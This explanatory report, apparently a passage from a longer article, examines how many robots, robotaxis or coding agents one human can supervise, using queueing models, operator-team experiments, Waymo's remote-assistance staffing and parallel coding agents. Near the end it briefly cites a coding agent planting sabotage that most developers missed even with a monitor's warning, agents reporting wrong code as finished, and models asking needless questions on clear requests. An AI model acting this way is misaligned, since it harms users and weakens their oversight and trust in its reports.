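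Other OFFSET researchers tried an even simpler kind of command in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), where the user marks regions of interest on a tablet. Each robot then continually adjusts its path so that the time the swarm spends in each place matches the importance the user gave it, and the user doesn't have to send the robots out again after each pass. The researchers had not yet tested how much of the user's attention this would save.

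### Commands in ordinary language

The OFFSET commanders received some of their instructions in ordinary language. A colleague would ask for surveillance of a certain building, and the commander would turn the request into a tactic by choosing from menus and sometimes drawing an area. A language model could do this translation. Olsen and Wood consider entering a command the smallest part of an interaction, so the model would save little time on a simple waypoint. It could save more on a tactic that needs an area, a set of vehicles and several other settings.

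A spoken request leaves out details that a menu would require. "Survey the building in the north-west corner" doesn't specify which sides to photograph or whether real drones may take off. If the software guesses wrongly, the mistake affects the whole group. It would therefore be sensible to show the commander the plan before any vehicle moves, although checking it would use up part of the time saved.

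### Failures inside the group

The main objection to commanding robots as a unit is that the group can appear to be doing well while some of its members have failed. If ten robots are searching a wood and one gets stuck behind a tree, the searched area on the map still grows. The operator may notice the stuck robot only when the search takes longer than expected, or not at all.

Kolling and colleagues describe a swarm experiment in which people did about as well when they saw only the swarm's centre and average direction as when they saw every robot's position. Such a summary leaves out a lot of distracting movement, but it can't show that one robot has stopped, so operators are more likely to miss the fault. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

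Showing every robot doesn't guarantee that people will notice a failure either. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. The swarms had between 4 and 24 drones, and their size often changed from one clip to the next. Small changes in size had little effect on accuracy. Compared with clips that followed a swarm of the same size, people were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight drones and more accurate when it had just shrunk by eight. Operators may therefore be especially likely to miss a lost robot just after many others have joined.

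Software could often report a vanished drone automatically, as Hunt and colleagues point out, but only if the connection works. During one OFFSET shift, the position data fell at least half a minute behind, and the commander kept assigning tasks without knowing where the vehicles were.

A partial remedy is to let the operator command the group but take control of part of it when necessary. In one study that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators did best when they combined automatic spreading with waypoints for selected parts of the swarm. The RoboFlag players also did best when they combined plays with manual control.

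When one command directs the whole team, the time spent helping individual robots limits the team's size. Suppose team commands take 20 per cent of the operator's time, and each robot also needs 10 seconds of individual help every 1,000 seconds, which takes another 1 per cent. The operator could supervise 80 robots with no time to spare, or 50 if they should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. If the display doesn't show failures, the operator will seem able to command any number of robots, while more and more of them stand idle. A test of fan-out with team commands therefore has to count the robots that are still doing useful work, as Olsen and Wood did.

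## What changes when several operators share one fleet?

When a fleet is too large for one person, someone has to decide who looks after which robots. Under fixed assignment, each operator is responsible for some of the robots. In a shared pool, any free operator helps any robot that needs it, as in a call centre. Air traffic control uses fixed assignment, giving each controller a sector of airspace.

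### Four operators and forty robots

Suppose four operators have 40 robots like those in the single-operator queue. Each robot runs for 90 seconds on average and then needs 10 seconds of attention, and both times vary exponentially. If each operator owns ten robots, the fleet is just four copies of that queue. In a pool, all requests join one line and up to four robots get help at once. With P(k) again the share of time during which k robots need attention, the calculation becomes

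P(k + 1) = P(k) × (40 − k) / (9 × m)

where m is k + 1 or 4, whichever is smaller.

| Arrangement | Robots working | Robots queuing | Wait per stop | Operators busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators with ten robots each | 30.0 | 6.7 | 20 s | 83% |
| Two pairs, each sharing 20 robots | 31.6 | 4.9 | 14 s | 88% |
| One pool of four operators and 40 robots | 32.8 | 3.5 | 10 s | 91% |

When each operator is assigned specific robots, one operator may sit idle while three robots wait for a colleague. If operators share the whole fleet, no robot waits while anyone is free. Sharing between just two people provides more than half of the benefit.

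Pooling increases output by using the operators' idle time, so they are busier. If operators should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, pooling adds no robots, because four people can supervise 28 under either arrangement and a 29th would take the pool past the limit. But with 28 robots, pooling cuts the average wait from 10 seconds to 2.

This arithmetic assumes that every operator can help every robot equally fast. In a pool, operators often have to help a robot that they haven't looked at for some time, or that a colleague left in an unexpected place. If regaining context adds about 1.6 seconds to each interaction, the pool of 40 keeps no more robots working than the separate groups do, and its operators are busy 97 per cent of the time. Crandall and Cummings measured a similar delay, in a different task, when software chose the next vehicle for the operator.

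The arithmetic also leaves out communication between operators, two people working on the same problem, and problems that each person leaves to the other. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey cite a proof that one shared queue gives shorter average waits than separate queues when requests arrive at random. They add that sharing a queue is not always better when people differ in ability and effort.

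### Twelve robots each, or 24 between two

Researchers in Pittsburgh compared the two arrangements in their search-and-rescue simulation, where pairs of people looked for victims with 24 robots. Either each person controlled 12 robots or both shared all 24. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), people set waypoints for the robots. Pairs who divided the robots searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared them, but found no more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) also tested robots that planned their own paths. This improved the results, but the effects of team organisation were "equivocal". *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes the same comparison, so these papers are probably not independent evidence.

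In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien studied 30 pairs of operators who shared a pool of robots, could talk freely and had no instructions on how to cooperate. Twelve pairs split the robots between them, 11 controlled all of them jointly, and seven did something in between. The pairs with joint control found more victims than those that split the robots and marked the victims' positions more accurately, but they missed more of the victims that appeared on camera.

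Automation explains part of this difference. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own paths, compared with three of the 12 split pairs. Pairs with such robots found more victims overall (15.9 versus 12.3). In a separate analysis that allowed for automation, organisation still affected the number of victims found per area searched, but the effect was only just significant (p = 0.042).

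Sharing caused confusion too. People who shared a pool of robots later deleted nearly half of the victim marks they made, compared with about 16 per cent for people with their own robots. When those sharing a pool set waypoints by hand, three or four of the 24 robots never received any. The records don't show whether each person thought the other had dealt with those robots or both were too busy.

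The pool's main advantage is that a free operator can help a busy operator's robots, but the experiment offered few chances to do so. The self-navigating robots explored as much ground without assistance as with it, so few breakdowns had to wait for an operator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the work was watching the cameras.

### Who does the work in a pool?

Gao and colleagues used the same simulation with 24 other pairs and self-navigating robots. Each pair used one of the two arrangements for three 25-minute sessions. Again, the numbers of victims found, errors and missed victims didn't differ significantly between the arrangements. But people who shared a pool reported a lower workload, especially less effort and frustration, and spent less time steering robots by hand (1,055 seconds instead of 1,167).

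Gao and colleagues attribute this to "backup behaviour", in which team members help each other do their jobs. The more heavily loaded member of a pair reported a lower workload in pools than under fixed assignment, while the other member's workload did not differ. The two members also differed more in how many victims they found when they worked in pools, so the more capable person seems to have taken on more of the search.

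Pool pairs talked for about three minutes per session, and the others for less than one. Pool pairs who talked more made fewer errors. They may have caught each other's mistakes, or better-organised pairs may simply have talked more. Some pairs needed to talk less because they divided the robots by number or location, while remaining free to help each other.

Gao and colleagues then simulated the teams and made one operator up to six times slower. Under fixed assignment, the slow operator was busy about three times as long as the partner. In the pool, the slow operator was busy only about one and a half times as long, and the number of missed victims rose more slowly. In another test, one operator sometimes ignored the queue for five seconds when idle. In the pool, the partner then did more of the work, and fixed assignment shared the load more fairly when requests were spread evenly across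 the robots. On this evidence, a pool is most useful where some robots or operators run into much more trouble than others.

### Dividing the work by type

A team can also give each person one kind of job. Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, studied ten teams of three people, each with three simulated vehicles. In the mission, unknown contacts appeared on a map, and a scout vehicle had to identify each one. A rescue vehicle then dropped aid to friendly contacts, and an armed vehicle destroyed hostile ones (full paper in NIST's *PerMIS 2009 Proceedings*, 2009).

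In specialised teams, one person controlled all the scouts, another all the rescue vehicles and the third all the armed ones. In mixed teams, each person controlled one vehicle of each type, so any of the three could take a new contact. Every vehicle had a fixed operator in both arrangements, and only the contacts could be shared.

Specialised teams dealt with contacts faster overall. They slowed down when contacts arrived in two bursts instead of every 30 seconds, while mixed teams did about as well either way. This is the same trade-off as between fixed assignment and a pool. Shared work handles surges better but takes time to coordinate. The evidence is limited because there were only ten teams and most did worse in their first session, whatever the arrangement.

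Teams with fixed roles also spent time coordinating. Mekdeci and Cummings first simulated specialised teams without communication, since nobody needed to agree on who would do what. When contacts arrived steadily, the simulated teams finished faster than the real ones. The records showed that people in the real teams had sent messages and checked on each other, and the simulation matched the results once it included this.

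*Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015) examines why the mixed teams were slower. On average, these teams sent a vehicle to a contact that already had one 16.65 times, compared with 9.75 times for specialised teams. Two people in a mixed team tried to carry out the same task an average of 3.4 times, which never happened in specialised teams. In one exchange, two operators claimed the same contact, and the third had to tell one of them to take a different one.

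The display was partly the cause, because operators saw their colleagues' vehicles only if they pressed a button. In a second experiment, tools for sharing information reduced duplicate assignments, improved performance and lowered workload. A pool therefore needs at least a clear sign that someone has already taken a robot or a task. The search-robot display in the earlier pool experiment provided this with a label that changed when a partner took over the steering.

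### Two people, less than twice the output

None of these experiments tested whether a second operator is worth having. Whetten and colleagues compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs who shared the same number of robots. Half had six robots for finding bombs inside buildings, and the others had those six plus eight that swept for mines outside. If partners gave a robot opposing commands, it followed the latest one.

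| After 20 minutes | One person | A pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, out of 12 (bomb robots only) | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use (bomb robots only) | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found, out of 65 (both kinds of robot) | 28 | 30.5 |

Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain in bombs to task saturation, because with only five buildings, a few more active robots made little difference. For the mines they propose **task diffusion**, in which the remaining work gets harder and less useful as a team progresses. Most mines lay around the entrances to buildings, where people knew to look. Once a pair had cleared those, it had to search for scattered mines that mattered less.

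A second operator made the job easier. In the condition with both kinds of robot, each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. Each member also had over a third fewer robots in use. Measured fan-out fell because each person had less work, not because the operators were less capable.

Pairs often divided the work, with one person on mines and the other on bombs. The more unequally two partners used the mine robots, the more mines the pair found (r = 0.89). This is weaker evidence for specialisation than the high correlation suggests, because it comes from only eight pairs and the measure also rises when one person simply uses more mine robots. No such relationship appeared for bombs.

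Whetten and colleagues simulated the effect of spare operator time, using robots whose performance climbs steadily, up to a maximum, while an operator attends to them. An operator with ten robots could only just keep each one up to standard. Two operators with five robots each could improve theirs further, and together they did better than the single operator, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication. Each simulated operator had a separate group, so the result supports giving each operator fewer robots more than it supports pooling. The result also depends on the assumption that extra attention helps, which is not true of a swarm that needs time to settle.

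### When help also teaches the fleet

In the cases discussed so far, a person's help restored one robot and didn't change the others. In fleet learning, all the robots run the same control program, and a person's corrections become training data for that program. Helping one robot can therefore lengthen the neglect time of every robot in the fleet.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide several remote supervisors among such robots. Software gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. Their own method ranks robots in this order:

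1. robots that have failed and need a person to reset them;
2. robots that are unsure what to do, which the software detects by training several versions of the control program and measuring how much they disagree;
3. robots that the software predicts are likely to fail soon.

Early in training, the method leaves failed robots idle and has the supervisors teach a few others, because a robot that still can't do the task would fail again after a reset.

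Hoque and colleagues judge a method by its **return on human effort**. For N robots and M supervisors, it is

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping)

Adding 1 to the helping time avoids division by zero when nobody helps. In the tests, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and a unit of helping time was a hundred steps. If 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks and receive 299 units of help, the return is 0.1 × 600 / (299 + 1) = 0.2. If the robots learn to do the same work with 149 units, the return doubles to 0.4.

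The measure is a flawed guide to staffing. The number of supervisors, M, is in the numerator, so expanding a team from ten supervisors to twenty would double the return even if the new ones never helped. The measure is therefore best for comparing methods that use the same numbers of people and robots, which is mainly how Hoque and colleagues used it.

They simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Their method completed the most tasks in all three, and its return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. They also varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. In the walking tasks, one supervisor couldn't reset robots as fast as they fell, ten gave the highest return, and 50 achieved little more than 25 did.

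The simulated supervisors were trained programs that understood every robot's situation immediately and could switch between robots without delay. The results, like the queueing example, therefore leave out the time a person needs to regain context. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the method was only slightly ahead. One likely reason is that people often choose between several equally good actions, and a robot trained on such choices appears unsure even when any of the actions would work.

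Later researchers have kept the idea of sharing one person's help among many learning robots, as in the 2023 fleet of robot arms and the ten-robot estimate in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), both described earlier. In both cases, real people provide the help instead of trained programs.

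## How many vehicles does each remote operator cover in working fleets?

A shared pool of remote staff supports Waymo's driverless taxis in several US cities. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, compared with four to twelve vehicles per person in most of the experiments.

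The two kinds of number describe different jobs. Waymo's agents don't watch or drive the cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to the pool of agents, and a free agent with the right certification answers it. The car's software then determines whether to follow the advice. The agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

### What seven companies told a senator

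In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US developers of self-driving vehicles how their remote staff work. All seven replied, but none disclosed how often staff step in, according to his office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how remote staff work with Aurora's driverless trucks, and the other companies sent similar letters.

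| Company | What remote staff may do | What the company disclosed about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions, suggest a path | About 70 agents on duty, half of its agents in the US and half in the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path, drive it slowly as a last resort | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto, no numbers |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess a scene or suggest a path on request | Several US centres, no numbers |
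| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | Two US centres, 12-hour shifts, no numbers |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | One centre with a "relatively small number" of agents |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | One centre in Las Vegas, no numbers |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US centres, no numbers |

Waymo is therefore the only one of the seven whose operator-to-vehicle ratio an outsider can estimate, but it told Markey that the ratio was confidential. Its representatives also declined to give the ratio at a San Francisco hearing in March, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

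### From a ratio to minutes of attention

If one operator is on shift for every 40 active vehicles, each vehicle can get at most 60/40 = 1.5 minutes of attention per hour on average, assuming the operator never pauses. If the operator should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, that falls to about one minute. The ratio limits how much help the vehicles can receive, but it doesn't show how much they need.

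The calculation requires the number of people on shift, which is easy to confuse with the number employed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but Waymo's figure is for agents on duty. Keeping one seat filled all week takes 168 hours of work, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Seventy seats would need about 294 people, before any allowance for holidays and training. Waymo would then employ one agent for about every ten cars, while having one on duty for every 43.

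Some of the 3,000 cars are also parked, charging or under repair at any moment. Waymo's cars drive a little over four million miles a week. If we assume they average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment. Each agent then covers about 23 active cars and can give each up to 2.6 minutes per hour.

Measuring staffing per mile avoids having to count cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 10.6 seconds for each mile the fleet drives and 1.8 minutes for each of its 400,000 weekly trips. Companies would be much easier to compare if they published staffed hours and miles driven instead of only a ratio.

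Even then, an hour of remote work would involve different tasks at different companies. As a last resort, Tesla's operators may take direct control of a car that has stopped or is barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, during which they can't help any other car. Five minutes of driving takes as long as thirty ten-second answers, so a few such rescues could lower Tesla's ratio considerably. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stranded car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training.

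The job varies within Waymo's pool too. Some agents check whether a car is clean or empty, while a specialist team deals with collisions, police and towing. The figure of 70 includes this team but not the roadside crews and tow trucks that fetch a car when remote advice fails. Motional also sends people to a car when its remote staff can't solve the problem. A company could therefore report more cars per remote operator because it relied more on roadside staff.

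### How often the cars ask for help

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. Its cars often ask for advice while they keep working on the problem, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A request therefore doesn't mark the end of neglect time the way a toy robot stopping does. Estimating neglect time for these cars would require knowing how often a car can't continue safely and usefully without an answer. Interaction time is also known only roughly. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the usual exchange takes "only seconds".

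The most informative public figures are older and come from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex city driving. Cruise told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The share of time cars were assisted and the number of cars per assistant together imply that assistants were busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time.

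Cruise's cars needed help for two to four per cent of each hour, or 1.2 to 2.4 minutes. Under the speed assumption above, Waymo's staffing in 2026 allowed up to 2.6 minutes for each hour of driving. Its agents could have kept up with cars that needed as much help as Cruise's, though with almost no spare time at the top of that range. Waymo's cars may well need much less help, but the ratio of 43 doesn't prove it, even though it is more than twice Cruise's.

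Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. The kind of help vehicles need can also change. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, though these shares don't show how far the total fell. If software learns to handle the easy problems first, the remaining ones may take longer to answer, and the number of cars per person would then rise more slowly than the request rate falls.

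Staffing will matter more as the fleet grows. Dimauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The number of agents has probably changed since February, so dividing the November fleet by February's 70 agents, which gives 64 cars each, is not a reliable estimate of the November ratio.

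Quick answers raise capacity only if they are right. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time. All seven companies say their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The case shows that the car can't be counted on to catch an agent's mistake, though not that the agent was rushed. A vehicle-to-operator ratio achieved through hasty answers would therefore be as misleading as one from an experiment where operators approved everything.

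### When hundreds of cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo director told the city's supervisors the cars had coped fairly well at first, but requests mounted as the blackout continued into the evening.

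The city's transport agency, SFMTA, collected the figures in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car. KQED and SFCTA both count these stops as cars when they write of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that nobody can be certain from the records alone that a car needed the remote help it received during a stop.

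Staffing that is ample on average can fail in such an event, as a simplified example shows. If all 829 cars send one question at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 questions a minute. The last car then waits nearly six minutes, even if the agents ignore every other city. Answering every car within a minute would take about 415 agents. The whole surge is less than seven hours of work, or 0.4 per cent of what 70 agents provide in a day, so it would barely change their average utilisation.

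The queueing calculations for pools assume that vehicles need help at unrelated times. Pooling therefore offers little protection when most requests have the same cause, such as a power cut.

The stopped cars then created more work. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each request goes to whichever agent is free and that agent treats the car as an isolated case. The early fan-out models were also based on the assumption that robots are independent.

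Calls also queued on Waymo's phone line for emergency services. San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. A shortage of remote agents doesn't explain all the delays, because the hotline and the roadside crews were overloaded too. KQED reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its crews or tow trucks had to retrieve.

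Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new pickups but didn't clear the cars already in the street. Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". The distinction matters for staffing because a car that stops and requests help when its software is uncertain is working as designed. This causes few problems as long as only a few cars need help at once.

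Waymo has since hired more staff for surges, though it wouldn't tell the city's supervisors how many. It has also reduced the need for extra staff. A Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now message the whole fleet in a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals needn't ask for help. This replaces hundreds of separate answers with a single command of the kind used for robot teams. It should work much better than adding agents when Waymo has foreseen the problem, but it won't help with a problem that nobody has recognised yet.

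Six months later, on 4 July 2026, a different shared problem stopped Waymo cars in the same city. They ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Remote advice can't move a car with an empty battery, so recovery depends on how quickly crews can reach the cars.

### Rules on staffing

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance of self-driving cars, according to Senator Markey's office, so there is no federal limit on how many cars one person may cover. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked safety officials to investigate the companies' practices. California has rules on training remote staff, and Zoox told Markey it follows them.

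California also requires companies, under a 2024 law (AB 1777), to staff a phone line from 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Companies decide how many people that takes. This is probably better than a fixed ratio, which would treat an agent who answers brief questions like one who drives cars remotely, and would allow the same number of cars per person during a blackout as on a quiet morning. However, the 30-second limit covers only the phone line, not how long a car stopped at a dark traffic signal can wait for an agent's answer.

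SFMTA wants state regulators to go further and require emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet, and exercises to test them. It also wants companies to disclose how often, where and for how long their cars stop. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof, after the blackout, that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake might block roads and cut communications as well as power, so a company that had prepared only for dark traffic signals could fail that test.

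Another option is to limit the number of cars according to how busy the staff are. Zoox told Markey that it tracks its remote staff's workload in real time. When they have too much to do, it can call in more people, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. This turns the utilisation limit from the experiments into an operating rule that adjusts automatically if cars start to need more help. It works best when demand builds gradually, because in a sudden blackout the cars that need help are already on the road.

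## Do the robot models apply to software agents?

A developer who runs several coding agents, which write and test programs, has much the same job as an operator with several robots. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer with three agents: one adds a feature to a website, one fixes a bug on the server and one writes tests. When the agent fixing the bug asks a question, the developer answers it while the other two keep working.

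Each software agent works alone for a while and then needs attention, so the concepts of neglect time and interaction time still apply. People also solve one problem at a time. The software engineer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* that he can review and finish only one significant change at a time. The models' other assumptions fit software agents less well.

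### Agents that edit the same files

The early models assume that one robot's work doesn't affect another's. This assumption often fails for coding agents, because two of them may change the same file, or one may need code that another hasn't finished. Long and colleagues asked 16 developers about their experience with agents, and 14 had seen overlapping or conflicting edits.

Robots in a maze have to share it, but a developer can give each agent its own copy of the project. This stops the agents from overwriting each other's work, but someone still has to combine the copies at the end. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, therefore recommends in its guide *Parallel sessions and subagents* that a single agent do tasks that share files, one after another.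 If five tasks all change the same file, four of five agents are surplus, like a third robot on a map with only two targets.

The assumption that robots are alike also needs changing for software agents. Several agents may run on the same language model, but the attention they need depends on their tasks. In Osmani (2026), *Your parallel Agent limit*, another software engineer finds two agents working on new design problems more tiring than four doing well-defined conversions of existing code. By November 2025, Willison had run at most six agents at once, all with the same instructions for updating six similar projects.

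### Finished and waiting

A neglected coding agent usually finishes its task or reaches a question it can't answer, and then waits, whereas a neglected drone may fly into a threat area. In its post *managing coding agents in parallel*, Superset, which makes software for this purpose, reports that most of its own agents spend more time waiting for review than working. That would be alarming in a fleet of drones, but with coding agents it mainly delays the work, because the finished code is still there an hour later.

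A developer can let agents' finished work accumulate. In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), Osmani recommends reviewing four agents' work in one sitting, because it takes effort to return to a task after doing something else. An operator whose strike drones have deadlines can't let tasks wait.

Waiting still causes problems. An agent with an unanswered question gets nothing done. One developer told Long and colleagues that by the time they got back to an agent, they had forgotten what they had asked it to do. An agent that has misunderstood its task may work for an hour on something the developer has to throw away. And if an agent can change a live system, such as a shop's customer database, it can do damage while nobody is watching, so the drone models fit such an agent better.

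Some neglect times are too short to use to supervise another agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes "micro-waits", brief, unpredictable periods when the agent is busy and the user has nothing to do. An operator can redirect other robots during a 40-second wait, but a developer may need longer to recall what another agent was doing.

Agents also interrupt people unnecessarily. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), the language models tested asked a needless question on 82 to 93 per cent of clear requests. For example, a user tells an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although there is only one. These questions reduce fan-out just as false alarms from robots do.

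### A wrong answer that looks finished

An operator can see that a toy robot stuck behind a tree has stopped, but a coding agent may report that a task is complete when the code is wrong. Its display then looks the same as it would if the code were right. Drone operators also missed problems, but a developer may have to inspect the code to discover one.

Many people don't inspect an agent's work closely. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had put into their code. Even when a monitoring program displayed a warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to find than deliberate sabotage, but these results suggest that counting the agents that have nominally finished is a poor way to measure fan-out. Interaction time has to include the time needed to check the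 work properly.

### The ceiling set by review

Redirecting a toy robot takes about 10 seconds, whether it has driven 40 metres or 400. An agent that works for longer usually produces more to check. Suppose interaction time is

IT = a + b × NT

Here a is the fixed time for each task, such as writing the instructions and recalling the context, and b is the review time for each unit of time the agent works. Putting this into the basic formula gives

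fan-out = NT / (a + b × NT) + 1

As NT grows, the fixed time a matters less and the fraction approaches 1/b, so fan-out can't exceed 1 + 1/b, however long the agents run. If an hour of agent work takes 10 minutes to review, b is 1/6 and the limit is 7. The table also includes a fixed time of 5 minutes per task.

| Time the agent works alone | Interaction time | Fan-out | Fan-out if no review were needed |
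|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 2.5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.0 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 5.0 | 13 |
| 4 hours | 45 minutes | 6.3 | 49 |
| 8 hours | 85 minutes | 6.6 | 97 |

This is the main difference from robots. Greater independence keeps raising a robot's fan-out, though more slowly if interactions take longer in a bigger team. With these agents, increasing independence from one hour to eight lets one person supervise fewer than two extra ones.

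The ceiling depends on how fast the developer can review work. At 10 minutes of review per hour of agent work, one person can check at most six hours' worth in an hour, and any further agents only lengthen the queue. If the developer should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the ceiling falls from seven agents to four. It would also fall from seven to four if agents did the same work in half the time, because each would need 10 minutes of review per half hour of work. The developer could still approve the same amount of work.

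Osmani reaches the same conclusion from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be split up limits the gain from doing the rest in parallel. In the example, the developer has to handle 10 of every 70 minutes of work, or one seventh, so running agents in parallel can be at most seven times as fast as running one at a time.

The 10-minute figure is only an illustration, and careful reading could take far longer. Long and colleagues quote estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. If an agent wrote continuously and the developer read every line, each minute of its work would take at least 3.5 minutes to read, and the ceiling would be below 1.3 agents. So if a developer keeps up with three agents, either the agents spend most of their time on other things, such as running tests, or the developer is skipping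 some of the code.

Review time may also not grow linearly with the amount of work. If large changes are harder to understand per line than small ones, fan-out will eventually fall as agents run for longer. If a good summary lets review time grow more slowly than the work, fan-out has no fixed ceiling. Willison finds code much easier to review when he has already chosen the approach and written a detailed specification. This lowers b but raises a, because he does more of the thinking before the agent starts.

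### How many agents people say they can manage

Most published statements about how many agents one person can supervise are personal accounts. Osmani says he can supervise at most three or four, and that three well-reviewed tasks give him more usable code than six half-supervised ones. He also reports Willison's remark that running four agents leaves a person worn out by 11 a.m. In February 2026, Willison lost track of a feature he had built the day before and had to recover it from an agent's logs. Another programmer, Peter Steinberger, says he runs three to eight agents at once.

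Gergely Orosz writes in *New trend*, a newsletter article on parallel agents, that the only people he had heard of using them successfully were senior engineers. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Orosz he was running parallel agents less than before because he could only review so much. Review is the hard part in these accounts, but none of these people measured how their output changed with the number of agents.

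Toolmakers' figures range more widely. Anthropic suggests starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while the user can keep up with reviewing the work. Superset, which sells software for running agents in parallel, said its staff could each reliably manage five to seven agents and aimed for 100 by the end of 2026. Its post includes no data on the quality of the work.

### How many they actually run

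*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week's use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in June 2026. It counted agents as simultaneous if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, 10.7 per cent never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

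OpenAI's staff know the tools well and have no limits on use, so their usage may show how other people will use agents later. The heaviest 1 per cent of users among them had agents running for about 71 hours a day in total, equivalent to about three running around the clock. At 10 minutes of review per hour of agent work, checking everything would take almost 12 hours a day. They presumably rely on automated checks or leave much of the work unread.

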